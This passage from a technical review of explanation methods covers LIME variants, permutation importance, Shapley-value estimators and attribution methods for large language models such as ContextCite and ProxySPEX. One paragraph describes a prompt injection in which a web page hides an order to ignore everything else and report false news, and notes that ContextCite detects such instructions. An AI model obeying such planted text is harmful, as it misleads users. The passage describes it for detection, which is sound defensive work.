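Larger widths gave steadier results, but they make the explanation less local. With 40 patches and a width of 5, a variant with only one unmasked patch still has a weight of about 0.2, so the coefficients partly describe how the network reacts to almost entirely grey pictures.

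GLIME, the team's own method, draws variants close to the original more often, instead of drawing all variants equally often and then shrinking most of their weights. One version gives the same answer that LIME would reach with unlimited variants, and 200 to 400 variants are enough for stable explanations. Someone still has to choose the neighbourhood's width, and there is no agreed rule for choosing it. *Green LIME* points out that a strongly curved output calls for a narrow neighbourhood, but the curvature is usually unknown and can differ between inputs. A width that suits one patient may therefore be wrong for another.

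### Surrogates that are not linear

A linear model can't represent an interaction however well the variants are sampled, so some researchers have replaced it. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) fit an ordinary decision tree to the variants, then turn its yes-or-no questions into gradual ones, much like those in Frosst and Hinton's soft tree. They adjust all the questions together to match the network more closely. The resulting tree gives nearly the same prediction for a patient just over an age threshold as for one just under it.

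They tested this on eight tables of data, from 150 iris flowers to 581,012 patches of forest. The network had four hidden layers (layers between input and output) of 512, 256, 128 and 64 units. The table below gives the $R^2$ between each surrogate's predictions and the network's on variants of the test cases. In the GLIME column, the surrogate is still linear but uses better sampling.

| Dataset | Linear (LIME) | Linear (GLIME) | Ordinary tree | Neural decision tree |
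|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.527 | 0.825 | 0.686 | 0.785 |
| Iris flowers | 0.554 | 0.640 | 0.777 | 0.860 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.420 | 0.395 | 0.518 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.243 | 0.510 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Forest cover | 0.362 | 0.590 | 0.556 | 0.632 |
| Californian house prices | 0.297 | 0.465 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.907 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| House prices in Ames, Iowa | 0.865 | 0.913 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

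The neural tree has the highest fidelity on six of the eight datasets. But GLIME's fidelity averages 0.66, compared with 0.51 for ordinary LIME and 0.60 for the ordinary tree, so much of LIME's low fidelity seems to come from its sampling. The methods may have drawn their variants from somewhat different neighbourhoods, which would make the comparison less exact.

The neural tree's explanations were also less consistent on some datasets. On the digits, the average similarity between repeated explanations was 0.82, compared with 0.98 for linear LIME. A similarity of 1 means that the coefficients are always in the same proportions. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos regard this inconsistency as a drawback of the tree's flexibility. They did not test whether people can read a tree whose questions have gradual answers.

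In a further experiment, they added hidden layers to the network one at a time. With three or more hidden layers, the linear surrogate's $R^2$ often fell below 0.2. The ordinary tree's fidelity levelled off or dropped after two or three layers, while the neural tree's stayed high. They conclude that linear models are "fundamentally incapable" of approximating the decision boundaries of deep networks.

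Their main results don't support such a strong conclusion. The network in those results had four hidden layers, yet the linear surrogate never scored below 0.24 and came close to 0.9 on two datasets. The task seems to matter at least as much as the depth. Adding layers also adds weights, so the experiment can't show which of the two caused the loss.

*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) uses a surrogate closer to a regression. The surrogate adds up hinge functions, each zero on one side of a threshold and a sloping line on the other. The product of two hinges represents an interaction. The method also draws all its variants from a limited region around the case, as the earlier linear method LEMON does.

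They tested the method on five tables of data about wine, diabetes, breast cancer, credit and liver disease. They used it to explain a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote), a simple probability model called naive Bayes, and a network with three hidden layers of 100 units. Averaged over the three models and six widths, the surrogate's typical error was 64.8% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than LEMON's.

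The comparison probably makes LIME look worse than it is. The error is the typical gap between two probabilities, so a surrogate that always predicted 50% would have an error of at most 0.5. LIME's error reached 0.985 in one test, perhaps because it drew its variants from a much wider region than the one used for scoring.

LEMON is the fairer comparison for the hinge surrogate, because it samples the same way and differs mainly in being linear. For the neural network at LIME's default width, the hinge surrogate's error averaged 0.24 and LEMON's 0.25, though LEMON did better on the breast cancer data. At a width of 0.5 the gap was larger, with 0.13 for the hinge surrogate and 0.17 for LEMON. Much of the 32% average improvement came from the random forests, whose output changes in sudden steps.

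### From small networks to large ones

The test networks in these two studies are tiny compared with a large language model. The larger has about 175,000 weights when it classifies irises, and the smaller has just over 20,000. Linear surrogates can fail even on networks with only a few layers, so we shouldn't assume that they work on larger ones. The results don't show how fast fidelity falls as networks grow. Both studies also used only tables, with between 4 and 80 features, so they don't show whether neural trees and hinges would still work on an image or a page of text.

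The mathematics of deep networks also suggests that depth alone rarely rules out linear surrogates. If a network's units replace negative sums with zero, the network follows a single linear formula as long as the same units stay at zero, however many layers it has. A linear surrogate can therefore match such a network exactly around almost any case, but in a complicated network the region where it does so may be too small to be useful.

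This works for blood values, which can change by tiny amounts, but not for words. The smallest possible change to "not good" removes a whole word, which is enough to reverse the effect of the other. For text, a linear surrogate can therefore fail even in the narrowest neighbourhood. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing users an estimate of the surrogate's fidelity with each explanation. For a network of any size, this estimate is better evidence about the individual prediction than an average from other networks, provided it comes from variants that were not used to fit the surrogate.

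## How is the importance of each input measured?

LIME's coefficients are one kind of feature importance, and they depend on the width of a neighbourhood that someone has to choose. Other measures need no such width, but they don't all measure the same thing. A person who asks how important age is to a model that predicts hospital stays may want to know:

- how much accuracy the model would lose without real information about age
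- how much of one patient's forecast is due to her age
- how much the forecast would change if she were slightly older.

The answers differ even for a linear regression that adds 0.05 days for each year of age. Suppose the patients' average age is 60, with a standard deviation of 20 years. For a 60-year-old patient, one more year would add 0.05 days, but her age doesn't move her forecast away from the average. For an 80-year-old, age adds one day relative to the average. Randomly shuffling the ages among patients would raise the average squared error by 2, which measures the loss of accuracy across all patients rather than the effect of age on any single forecast.

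*Null importance* (2026) treats feature importance as a family of such questions and defines each one by what would make a feature irrelevant. It also includes the causal question of whether changing a feature in the real world would change the outcome. Measuring what a network relies on doesn't show this. For example, a network may rely heavily on an applicant's district to predict whether she will repay a loan, even if moving to another district would not make her more likely to repay.

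### Shuffling one feature

Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on a feature. Breiman's *Random Forests* introduced it in 2001 for random forests, but it works for any model:

1. Run the trained model on cases with known outcomes and measure its error.
2. Shuffle one feature among the cases, so that each patient gets some other patient's age and keeps everything else.
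3. Run the model again without retraining it.
4. Take the rise in error as the feature's importance.

The shuffle keeps the same set of ages but breaks their connection with the outcomes. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, average over all swaps between two cases instead of using one random shuffle. They mostly report the ratio of the error after swapping to the original error, so 2 means the error doubles and 1 means the model doesn't rely on the feature. The ratio can fall below 1, for example if a model treats a feature as raising the outcome when the feature actually lowers it.

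Suppose the outcome equals an input $a$ with a variance of 1, and a network outputs $a$. Its error is zero, so the ratio of the errors after and before the shuffle is undefined, and we use their difference instead. After the shuffle, the network outputs another case's value, $a'$. The average of $(a-a')^2$ is the sum of the two variances, so the importance of $a$ is 2.

Suppose the data also contain $b$, an exact copy of $a$, perhaps because a hospital stores the same blood value in two places. Another network outputs the average of $a$ and $b$. It is just as accurate, but shuffling $a$ moves its output only half as far, which makes the squared error a quarter as large. $a$ and $b$ therefore each have an importance of 0.5. If the network averaged ten identical inputs, each would have an importance of only 0.02, although the network would be useless without them. Shuffling all ten together,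 in the same order, would give an importance of 2 again.

*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) proves that, in linear regression, shuffling a feature raises the average squared error by twice the feature's squared coefficient times its variance. In the hospital example, the increase is 2 × 0.05² × 20² = 2.

Another way to measure importance is to train a second model without the feature and compare the errors. In the example with two copies, removing either one wouldn't increase the error, because the new network would use the other. This comparison shows whether predicting the outcome requires the feature but, as Fisher and colleagues point out, it doesn't measure how much either model relies on it.

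Equally accurate models can rely on different features, so Fisher and colleagues also look for a feature's highest and lowest importance among all good models of a given type. They applied this method to COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether people will reoffend. Its formula is secret, so they studied models that predicted its scores fairly accurately. They concluded that race, sex and possible stand-ins for them were probably not the main factors in the scores. This conclusion holds for COMPAS only if at least one of these models relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does. They regarded computing this range for neural networks as an open problem.

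### Shuffles that create impossible cases

Shuffling an input's values can produce impossible combinations, such as retired children or people who finished school before they were born (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026, *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*). The network wasn't trained on such cases, so its errors on them may reveal little about how it handles real ones.

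A third network, which outputs $3a - 2b$, shows how large the effect can be. In the real data $a$ and $b$ are always equal, so the output equals $a$ and the network makes no errors. Yet shuffling $a$ raises its error by 18, and shuffling $b$ raises it by 8. Both increases come entirely from cases that shuffling creates, in which the two copies differ.

High accuracy doesn't remove this problem. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that for a perfect predictor, permutation importance under squared error equals the average squared change in the model's output when the feature gets a new value, which doesn't involve the true outcomes. A feature's importance to a nearly perfect network therefore depends almost entirely on how the network's output changes in the shuffled cases, including impossible ones.

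A restricted shuffle avoids most impossible cases. If age and wealth both help predict who will get promoted, an analyst can shuffle wealth only among people of the same age. Fisher and colleagues propose such a measure but warn that exact matches may be rare. They will be rare when there are many other features to match.

Borgonovo and colleagues instead predict each feature from the others, shuffle only the part the prediction doesn't explain, and add it back to the prediction. They first rescale the features to follow a bell curve, which keeps the new values within the range of the real ones. They prove that the new cases follow the same distribution as the originals if the features depend on one another in the way the rescaling assumes, which may not be exactly true of real data.

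A restricted shuffle also changes what the importance score measures. In the example with two copies, each copy perfectly predicts the other, so there is nothing left to shuffle and both get an importance of zero in all three networks. These scores are correct if analysts want to know what information a feature adds to the others, but misleading if they want to know which features the network uses.

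With either kind of shuffle, the analyst needs the true outcomes, which may be scarce on tasks where networks outperform people. The measure can also miss a feature that influences the output without improving accuracy. Suppose the outcome is $a$ and a network outputs $a + c$, where $c$ is a feature unrelated to $a$, with mean 0 and variance 1. The average squared error is 1 both before and after shuffling $c$, so the measure gives $c$ zero importance, although $c$ affects almost every output. To find such influences, people need a measure based on the outputs.

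### Reactions to small changes

Sensitivity analysis measures how strongly the output reacts to a very small change in each input:

$$R_i = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Sensitivity analysis needs neither true outcomes nor masking, but Samek and colleagues note that it explains changes in the output rather than the output itself. In one of their photographs, yellow flowers cover part of a rooster. Changing those pixels to show more of the bird would raise the score for "rooster", so the flowers get high sensitivity even though they aren't evidence of a rooster. The researchers also replaced small patches of 5,040 images with random values, starting with the patches each method ranked highest. The network's score fell more slowly with sensitivity rankings than with rankings from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the layers and divides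 it among the inputs.

### Dividing one output among its features

The Shapley value measures how much one output owes to each feature. It comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players according to what each one adds. In an explanation, the features are the players and the network's output is what they have won. If $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in the set $S$ are present, and there are $M$ features, the value of feature $i$ is

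$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The term in brackets is the change from adding feature $i$ to those in $S$. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

The two words in "not good" can be unmasked in only two orders. The network's score was 0.5 with both words masked, 0.4 with only "not" visible, 0.9 with only "good" visible, and 0.1 with both visible.

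| Order in which the words appear | Change from "not" | Change from "good" |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "good" | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3 |
| "good", then "not" | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −0.45 | 0.05 |

The two values add up to −0.40, the change from 0.5 to 0.1. They also equal the coefficients of the earlier regression with equal weights, but only because there are two features. Each word can be added either to an empty text or to the other word, and both methods count these two cases equally.

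With three features, each feature can be added to four possible sets of the other two. An equal-weight regression gives each set a weight of 1/4, while the Shapley value gives 1/3 each to the empty set and the full pair and 1/6 to each of the two single features. Suppose a network outputs 1 if all three words are present and 0 otherwise. Each word's Shapley value is 1/3, so the three values add up to the full output of 1. The regression's coefficients are 1/4 each and add up to only 3/4.

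Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, consider all explanations that start from a base value and add one number for each feature that is present. They show that only the Shapley values have all of these properties:

- Local accuracy: the base value and the features' numbers add up to the network's actual output.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the original case gets zero.
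- Consistency: if a network changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, its number doesn't fall.

These properties are reasonable, but local accuracy only guarantees that the explanation matches the network's score for the original case, not for partly masked variants. For "good" alone, the Shapley explanation gives 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55, but the network's score is 0.9. For "not" alone, it gives 0.05 instead of 0.4. Both are off by 0.35, twice the error of the equal-weight regression, which was off by 0.175 on all four variants. The Shapley explanation is exact only when both words are present or both are masked.

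Lundberg and Lee also tested whether Shapley values match people's intuitions. In one puzzle, three men share a prize of one dollar for each question that the best scorer among them answers correctly. They answer five, four and zero questions correctly, and the Shapley values divide the five dollars into 3, 2 and 0. In the other puzzle, a patient's sickness score is 5 if she has only one of fever and cough, 2 if she has both and 0 if she has neither. People's answers to both puzzles agreed much better with the Shapley values than with other methods.

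This is evidence that people find the division fair, but a fair division may not help them predict a model's behaviour. For a patient with both symptoms, each symptom has a Shapley value of 1. A doctor who saw these values would not guess that curing the cough would raise the score from 2 to 5.

### Shapley values from a regression

The exact formula requires the network's output for every subset of features. With 20 features, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets. A computer that runs the network a thousand times a second would take about 17 minutes to explain one prediction. With 30 features it would take 12 days, and a 50-word review would take more than 35,000 years.

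SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), the framework that Lundberg and Lee introduced, includes a faster method called Kernel SHAP. Like LIME, it fits a linear regression to the network's outputs on masked variants, but it weights the variants differently. Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression gives the Shapley values if it uses all the variants and a variant with $s$ of the $M$ features present has the weight

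$$\pi(s)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}$$

The formula divides by zero for the fully masked case and the original, so in practice the regression has to match the network exactly on those two. For "not good", it has to give 0.5 when both words are masked and 0.1 when neither is, so the two coefficients must add up to −0.4. Based on the scores for single words, the coefficients would be −0.1 for "not" and 0.4 for "good", which add up to 0.3. That is 0.7 too high. The two single-word variants have the same weight, so the best fit lowers each coefficient by 0.35, to −0.45 for "not" and 0.05 for "good".

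The weights are largest for variants with almost all features present or almost all missing, because these variants show the effect of a single feature on its own or when added to all the others. With 20 features, a variant with one feature present, or with one missing, has a weight of 0.05. A variant with ten present has a weight of about one millionth. The three properties determine these weights, so users don't have to choose a neighbourhood width as they do with LIME.

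When a model has more than a few features, Kernel SHAP can use only a sample of the variants, so its results can differ each time it is used, as LIME's do. In tests on two decision trees, Lundberg and Lee found that Kernel SHAP needed to run the model fewer times than a method that estimates each feature's value separately.

They also proposed Deep SHAP, which uses the network's internal structure to reduce the number of runs needed. It calculates contributions for small parts of the network and passes them back layer by layer. It treats the features as independent and replaces non-linear steps with linear approximations, so the result is usually an estimate. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes Deep SHAP as a rule of thumb for complex networks.

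### Exact values for trees, and trees as helpers

Decision trees allow a shortcut. A path with five questions involves at most five features, so no other feature can affect whether a variant follows it. The TreeSHAP algorithm goes through the tree and tracks what share of the subsets of each size would reach each leaf, without listing the subsets one by one.

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) shows that the time this takes grows in proportion to $TLD^2$, where $T$ is the number of trees, $L$ the number of leaves per tree and $D$ the depth. For 100 trees with 32 leaves each and a depth of five, $TLD^2$ is 80,000, whether the data have 20 features or 2,000. The values for a set of boosted trees are the sums of the values for the individual trees.

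The usual ranking of features in boosted trees is based on how much error the splits on each feature removed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that this ranking, unlike TreeSHAP, can violate consistency. For example, age could fall in the ranking even though the model had come to depend on it more.

TreeSHAP can't be applied directly to a deep network, but boosted trees can help to estimate a network's Shapley values. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, do this with a method called Tree MSR:

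1. Mask random selections of features in one case and record the network's outputs.
2. Train boosted trees to predict these outputs from a list of which features are present.
3. Calculate the trees' Shapley values exactly.
4. Use variants that the trees did not see in training to estimate the Shapley values of the trees' errors, and add these to the result.

The method works because the Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the Shapley values. If $g$ stands for the boosted trees, then

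$$\phi_i(v)=\phi_i(g)+\phi_i(v-g)$$

The trees are a local surrogate, but nobody has to read them. If they imitate the network badly, the correction becomes noisier, but the estimate remains unbiased. Low fidelity is therefore less harmful here than in LIME or a global surrogate, where the surrogate's mistakes become part of the explanation.

Witter and colleagues compared methods on eight datasets, using 40 runs of the model per feature. Permutation SHAP samples random orders of the features, and Leverage SHAP is a version of Kernel SHAP that chooses its variants more efficiently. The last column below is the square root of the reported error, which is roughly how far the estimates were from the true values, relative to the overall size of those values.

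| Method | Average relative squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation SHAP | 0.00148 | 3.8% |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.00088 | 3.0% |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.00046 | 2.1% |
| Tree MSR | 0.00014 | 1.2% |

Tree MSR had the lowest average error on seven of the eight datasets, but with fewer runs it did worse than Kernel SHAP because there was too little data to train the trees. The test may also favour Tree MSR. Witter and colleagues needed to know the true values, so they explained neural networks only on datasets with fewer than 30 features. On the larger datasets they explained random forests, which should be easier to imitate with boosted trees than a deep network would be. When all four methods are within 4% of the truth, most readers would probably draw the same conclusions from any of them.

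*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to interactions. For "not good", the interaction of the two words is 0.1 − 0.4 − 0.9 + 0.5 = −0.7, the same number as the extra term that made the earlier linear model exact. A reader who saw it alongside the individual values would learn that "not" reverses "good". The team used its method, ProxySHAP, to show which words and image patches interact in SigLIP-2, a network that scores how well an image matches a text. This took 2,048 runs of the network.

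On 54 datasets of tables, images, text and graphs, ProxySHAP had lower errors than the two leading methods it was meant to replace. But correcting for the trees' errors sometimes made the estimates worse. The random error in the correction grows quickly with the number of features and with the size of the groups whose interaction it estimates. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for cases with fewer than 30 features. Without the correction, explanations of larger cases include the trees' errors.

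### What replaces a missing feature

A better estimator comes closer to the Shapley value for a given way of masking, but it can't show whether the masking was sensible. Masking a word simply deletes it, but a loan applicant's income needs some number in its place, and there are three common ways to choose it:

- A fixed baseline uses the same number every time, such as the income of a typical applicant.
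- Independent sampling draws incomes at random from all applicants and averages the network's outputs.
- Conditional sampling draws only from incomes that are plausible given the applicant's remaining features.

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) lists "marginal" and "interventional" as other names for the Shapley values that independent sampling produces, and "observational" as another name for those that conditional sampling produces.

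The choice matters when features are correlated. Suppose the bank's network receives an applicant's income and the average income of her district, both in standard deviations from the mean, and outputs her income as the score. The correlation between the two features is 0.8, so someone whose district is at −2 has an expected income of −1.6. One applicant has −2 for both features.

| Replacement | Base score | Shapley value of income | Shapley value of district |
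|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline: an approved applicant with 1 for both features | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| Independent sampling | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Conditional sampling | 0 | −1.2 | −0.8 |

Under conditional sampling, the district gets a share because it carries information about income. A poor district lowers the expected score from 0 to −1.6 when the income is missing, and has no effect when the income is known. The district's share is the average of these two effects, −0.8.

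A fixed baseline takes little compute, because each variant needs only one run of the network. It explains why this applicant scored 3 points less than a particular approved one, which suits a lender who has to give reasons for a refusal. But the explanation depends on the baseline chosen. A feature that equals its baseline gets an importance of zero, however heavily the network relies on it, because replacing it changes nothing.

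*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a causal argument for independent sampling. Learning that someone lives in a poor district suggests that her income is probably low. But typing a lower district figure into the bank's computer changes neither the income field nor the score. An explanation of the network should describe what happens when someone changes an input, so the other inputs should not change with it. In the table, only conditional sampling assigns importance to the district, which the network ignores.

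Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional sampling but suggested independent sampling as an easier-to-compute approximation. Janzing and colleagues think SHAP should have been defined with independent sampling, so they consider it a mistake to "improve" SHAP by making it more conditional, as later work has tried to do.

Independent sampling creates impossible cases, just as free shuffling does. The table shows how this affects the results for the three networks with identical inputs $a$ and $b$. In the case being explained, both inputs are 1, while the average of each is 0.

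| Network's output | Rise in error from shuffling $a$ and $b$ | Shapley values, independent sampling | Shapley values, conditional sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 2 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| $(a+b)/2$ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| $3a-2b$ | 18 and 8 | 3 and −2 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The networks agree on every case that can occur in the data, so conditional sampling can't tell them apart. Independent sampling can, but only because it tests them on cases that can't occur in the data. Whether this is a fault depends on whether such cases could arise later. If a hospital starts to measure $a$ with a new instrument that reads slightly too high, the two copies will differ, and the third network will triple the instrument's error. Someone overseeing the network would want to know that in advance.

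Conditional sampling is more useful for finding indirect influence. Suppose a lender's network ignores ethnicity but relies on the district, and the two are correlated. Conditional sampling can give ethnicity a non-zero value, while independent sampling always gives it zero. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a dispute over whether giving an unused input a non-zero value is a strength or a paradox, and finds serious problems with both sampling methods. The non-zero value can help someone check a lender for discrimination, but it doesn't show whether the network used ethnicity or something related to it.

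Conditional sampling is also hard to do well because the analyst needs a second model of how the features depend on one another, and any errors in that model affect the explanation. *shapiq* (2024), which presents a software package for Shapley values, notes that a comparison of several such methods found no clear winner. Some researchers add causal knowledge instead. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) describes one version that requires a diagram of which features cause which, but for many datasets nobody can draw one with confidence.

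*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) recommends independent sampling to explain a model and conditional sampling to study relationships in the data. Independent sampling seems right for most oversight of a network, because a faithful explanation reflects what the network uses. A medical researcher who wants to know which measurements carry information about a disease has more reason to choose conditional sampling. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) mainly uses conditional sampling, although it acknowledges that this method can credit a feature the model ignores.

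Even exact methods require a choice of how to replace input values. One version of TreeSHAP draws replacement values independently from a set of reference cases, while another approximates conditional sampling by following how the training cases divided at each question. Two analysts can therefore report different values for the same prediction from the same trees without either making a calculation error.

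## Do these methods work on large language models?

Most of the networks described so far take a row of data or a picture as input and return one number or a few probabilities. A large language model (LLM) may take hundreds of sentences and return a paragraph. Each run requires a lot of computation, so an analyst can do fewer runs even though there are more features to test.

Words also interact strongly, as in "not good", but a long text has too many combinations of words to test them all. A text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples.

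### Turning an answer into a number

Masking methods need a number from each run, but an LLM produces text. It writes one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Analysts therefore let the model answer once with the full input and keep that answer. For each masked variant, they calculate the probability that the model would have written the same answer again:

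$$p(R\mid C,Q)=\prod_{i} p(r_i\mid C,Q,r_1,\dots,r_{i-1})$$

Here $Q$ is the question, $C$ is whatever remains of the text the model was given, and $r_1, r_2, \dots$ are the tokens of the original answer $R$. If removing a sentence lowers this probability from 0.8 to 0.01, the answer depended on that sentence.

Long answers have tiny probabilities. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003. Many researchers therefore use perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. In this example it is 1/0.9, or about 1.11, whatever the length of the answer. A higher perplexity means that the model assigned lower probabilities to the answer's tokens on average.

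Both scores measure how likely the exact wording is, so they get worse if removing a sentence makes the model phrase the same answer differently. Both also require the model's probabilities for a text the analyst chooses, which companies that sell access to their models often don't provide.

### Finding the sentences behind an answer

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, applied the idea behind LIME to documents. Their method works as follows:

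1. Split the documents into sentences and let the model answer the question.
2. Remove a random selection of sentences, and repeat this for perhaps 32 different selections.
3. For each selection, calculate the probability $p$ of the original answer and convert it to log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.
4. Fit a lasso regression that predicts the log-odds from which sentences are present. Each sentence's coefficient is its score.

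A linear model can predict any number, but a probability can't go above 1. Log-odds have no such limit. On this scale, a rise from 0.9 to 0.99 is about as large as a rise from 0.5 to 0.9.

In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences, and ContextCite needed only 32 runs. An ordinary regression can't determine 98 coefficients from 32 results, but the lasso can if nearly all the coefficients are zero. Two sentences were mainly responsible for this answer, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

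Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on answers and summaries by Llama-3-8B and a smaller model, Phi-3-mini. With 32 runs, it matched or beat several alternatives, including removing one sentence at a time. Another alternative used attention weights, the numbers that control how much each token draws on the others. This did nearly as well on Llama but poorly on Phi-3-mini, so it is not a dependable substitute.

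The method is also useful for security. An attacker can hide an instruction in a web page, such as an order to ignore everything else and report false news, and an LLM that reads the page may follow it. ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential part of the text in more than 95% of successful attacks. Such an instruction is easy to find, however, because it changes the answer on its own. A linear surrogate works less well when an answer depends on a combination of sentences.

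### Finding the interactions that matter

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, introduced a method that searches long inputs for the few large interactions, such as the −0.7 for "not good". SPEX (Spectral Explainer) and its successor, ProxySPEX, write the model's score as a Fourier series, which has one coefficient $F(T)$ for every possible group $T$ of features:

$$f(S)=\sum_{T}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}F(T)$$

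Here $S$ is the set of visible features. A coefficient is added if an even number of its group's features are visible and subtracted if the number is odd. "Not good" has four coefficients:

| Group | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| No words | 0.475 |
| "not" | 0.225 |
| "good" | −0.025 |
| "not" and "good" | −0.175 |

With both words visible, the sum is 0.475 − 0.225 + 0.025 − 0.175 = 0.1, the network's score for the phrase. The last coefficient, −0.175, is a quarter of the −0.7 interaction. The equal-weight linear model leaves out only this term, so it was off by 0.175 on every variant.

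The series shows which terms an analyst can drop. The $R^2$ is 0.63 without the interaction, but 0.99 without "good" if the interaction is kept. An input with $n$ features has $2^n$ coefficients, so both methods work only if nearly all of them are close to zero. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) found that only a small fraction of the interactions in LLMs were large, which supports this assumption.

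SPEX chooses its masks in advance so that the scores can be combined into sums of many coefficients. Large coefficients are rare, so many of these sums contain only one large coefficient. SPEX then measures the sum again with some features switched between visible and masked. This flips the coefficient's sign if an odd number of the switched features belong to its group, so the pattern of flips over several measurements identifies the group. Error-correcting codes use the same mathematics to recover a message from a noisy signal. For 100 features and interactions among up to five features, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model, which is too much computation for a large model.

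### How ProxySPEX uses boosted trees

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced this cost by replacing the coded masks with random ones and fitting boosted trees to the results:

1. Mask random selections of words, sentences or image patches.
2. Run the model on each variant and record its score.
3. Train boosted trees to predict the score from which features are visible.
4. Calculate the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly.
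5. Keep the largest coefficients, typically about 200.
6. Fit the remaining coefficients to the recorded scores again, if this improves predictions on variants left out of the fit.

The fourth step works upwards from the leaves of each tree. Suppose a tree splits first on whether "not" is visible and then on whether "good" is. If "not" is masked, the leaves are 0.5 without "good" and 0.9 with it, so their average is 0.7 and half their difference (the first minus the second) is −0.2. If "not" is visible, the leaves are 0.4 without "good" and 0.1 with it, so the average is 0.25 and half the difference is 0.15. The same calculation then combines the two branches. The averages 0.7 and 0.25 give coefficients of 0.475 for the empty group and 0.225 for "not". The half-differences −0.2 and 0.15 give −0.025 for "good" and −0.175 for the pair. With several trees, each group's coefficient is the sum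 of its coefficients in the individual trees.

Boosted trees suit this task because strong interactions in LLMs usually contain smaller strong ones. For example, if three words interact strongly, pairs of them usually do too. Butler and colleagues checked this on 20 examples each from a movie review task and an image captioning task. They took the groups of features with the largest coefficients and removed one feature from each. More than 80% of the resulting smaller groups also had coefficients among the largest. A tree can therefore find a large group by adding one feature at a time. The trees did worse in simulations where large groups mattered but their parts did not.

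### How well ProxySPEX did

The tests covered four tasks. The paper's main text lists Llama models with 8 billion weights for the two question-answering tasks, but its appendix lists one with 3 billion.

| Task | Features per example | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging movie reviews | 256–512 words | DistilBERT, a small text classifier | Log-odds of "positive" |
| HotpotQA (questions that require facts from several articles) | 64–128 sentences | Llama | Perplexity of the original answer |
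| DROP (questions that require counting, adding or sorting) | 256–512 words | Llama | Perplexity of the original answer |
| Matching images and captions | 60–85 patches and words | CLIP | How well the image and caption match, compared with other pairs |

On average across the tasks, ProxySPEX predicted the models' scores on new masked variants about 15% to 25% better than a lasso regression without interactions. As the number of runs grew, ProxySPEX kept improving after the lasso had stopped. On the movie reviews and captions, ProxySPEX matched SPEX with about a tenth of the runs. It was only about three times faster on the reviews and five times faster on the captions, because fitting the trees also takes time.

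The paper uses "faithfulness" to mean $R^2$ on masked variants, which is a measure of fidelity. The masks were random, so a typical variant lacked about half its words. A surrogate can predict such fragments well on average and still be wrong about the complete text, which is the input people want explained. SHAP's values add up to the right score for the complete text, but Butler and colleagues found that on these tasks they predicted the fragments worse than guessing the average score.

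In the tests on reviews and captions, about 200 coefficients kept nearly all of the fidelity. That is far fewer than the $2^{256}$ possible groups, but more than most people would read for a single answer. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that interactions are harder to understand than separate scores. A reader would probably look at only the top few coefficients. For a HotpotQA question about a 128-sentence text, the strongest three-way interaction that SPEX found was between the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

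Thies and colleagues point out that ProxySPEX returns the interactions of the trees rather than those of the model. Correcting for the difference is rarely practical for long texts, because for interactions of up to three features, the number of runs should be much larger than the square of the number of features. A 300-word text would need far more than 90,000 runs.

### Explaining parts of the model

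The features can also be parts of the model. Each layer of an LLM contains attention heads, components that move information from one token to another. Butler and colleagues switched off random selections of heads in Llama-3.1-8B and recorded how many questions about American history the model answered correctly. They studied three groups of 96 heads, from the early, middle and late layers, and tested 5,000 selections in each group. Collecting the data for one group took about two and a half hours on one high-end processor.

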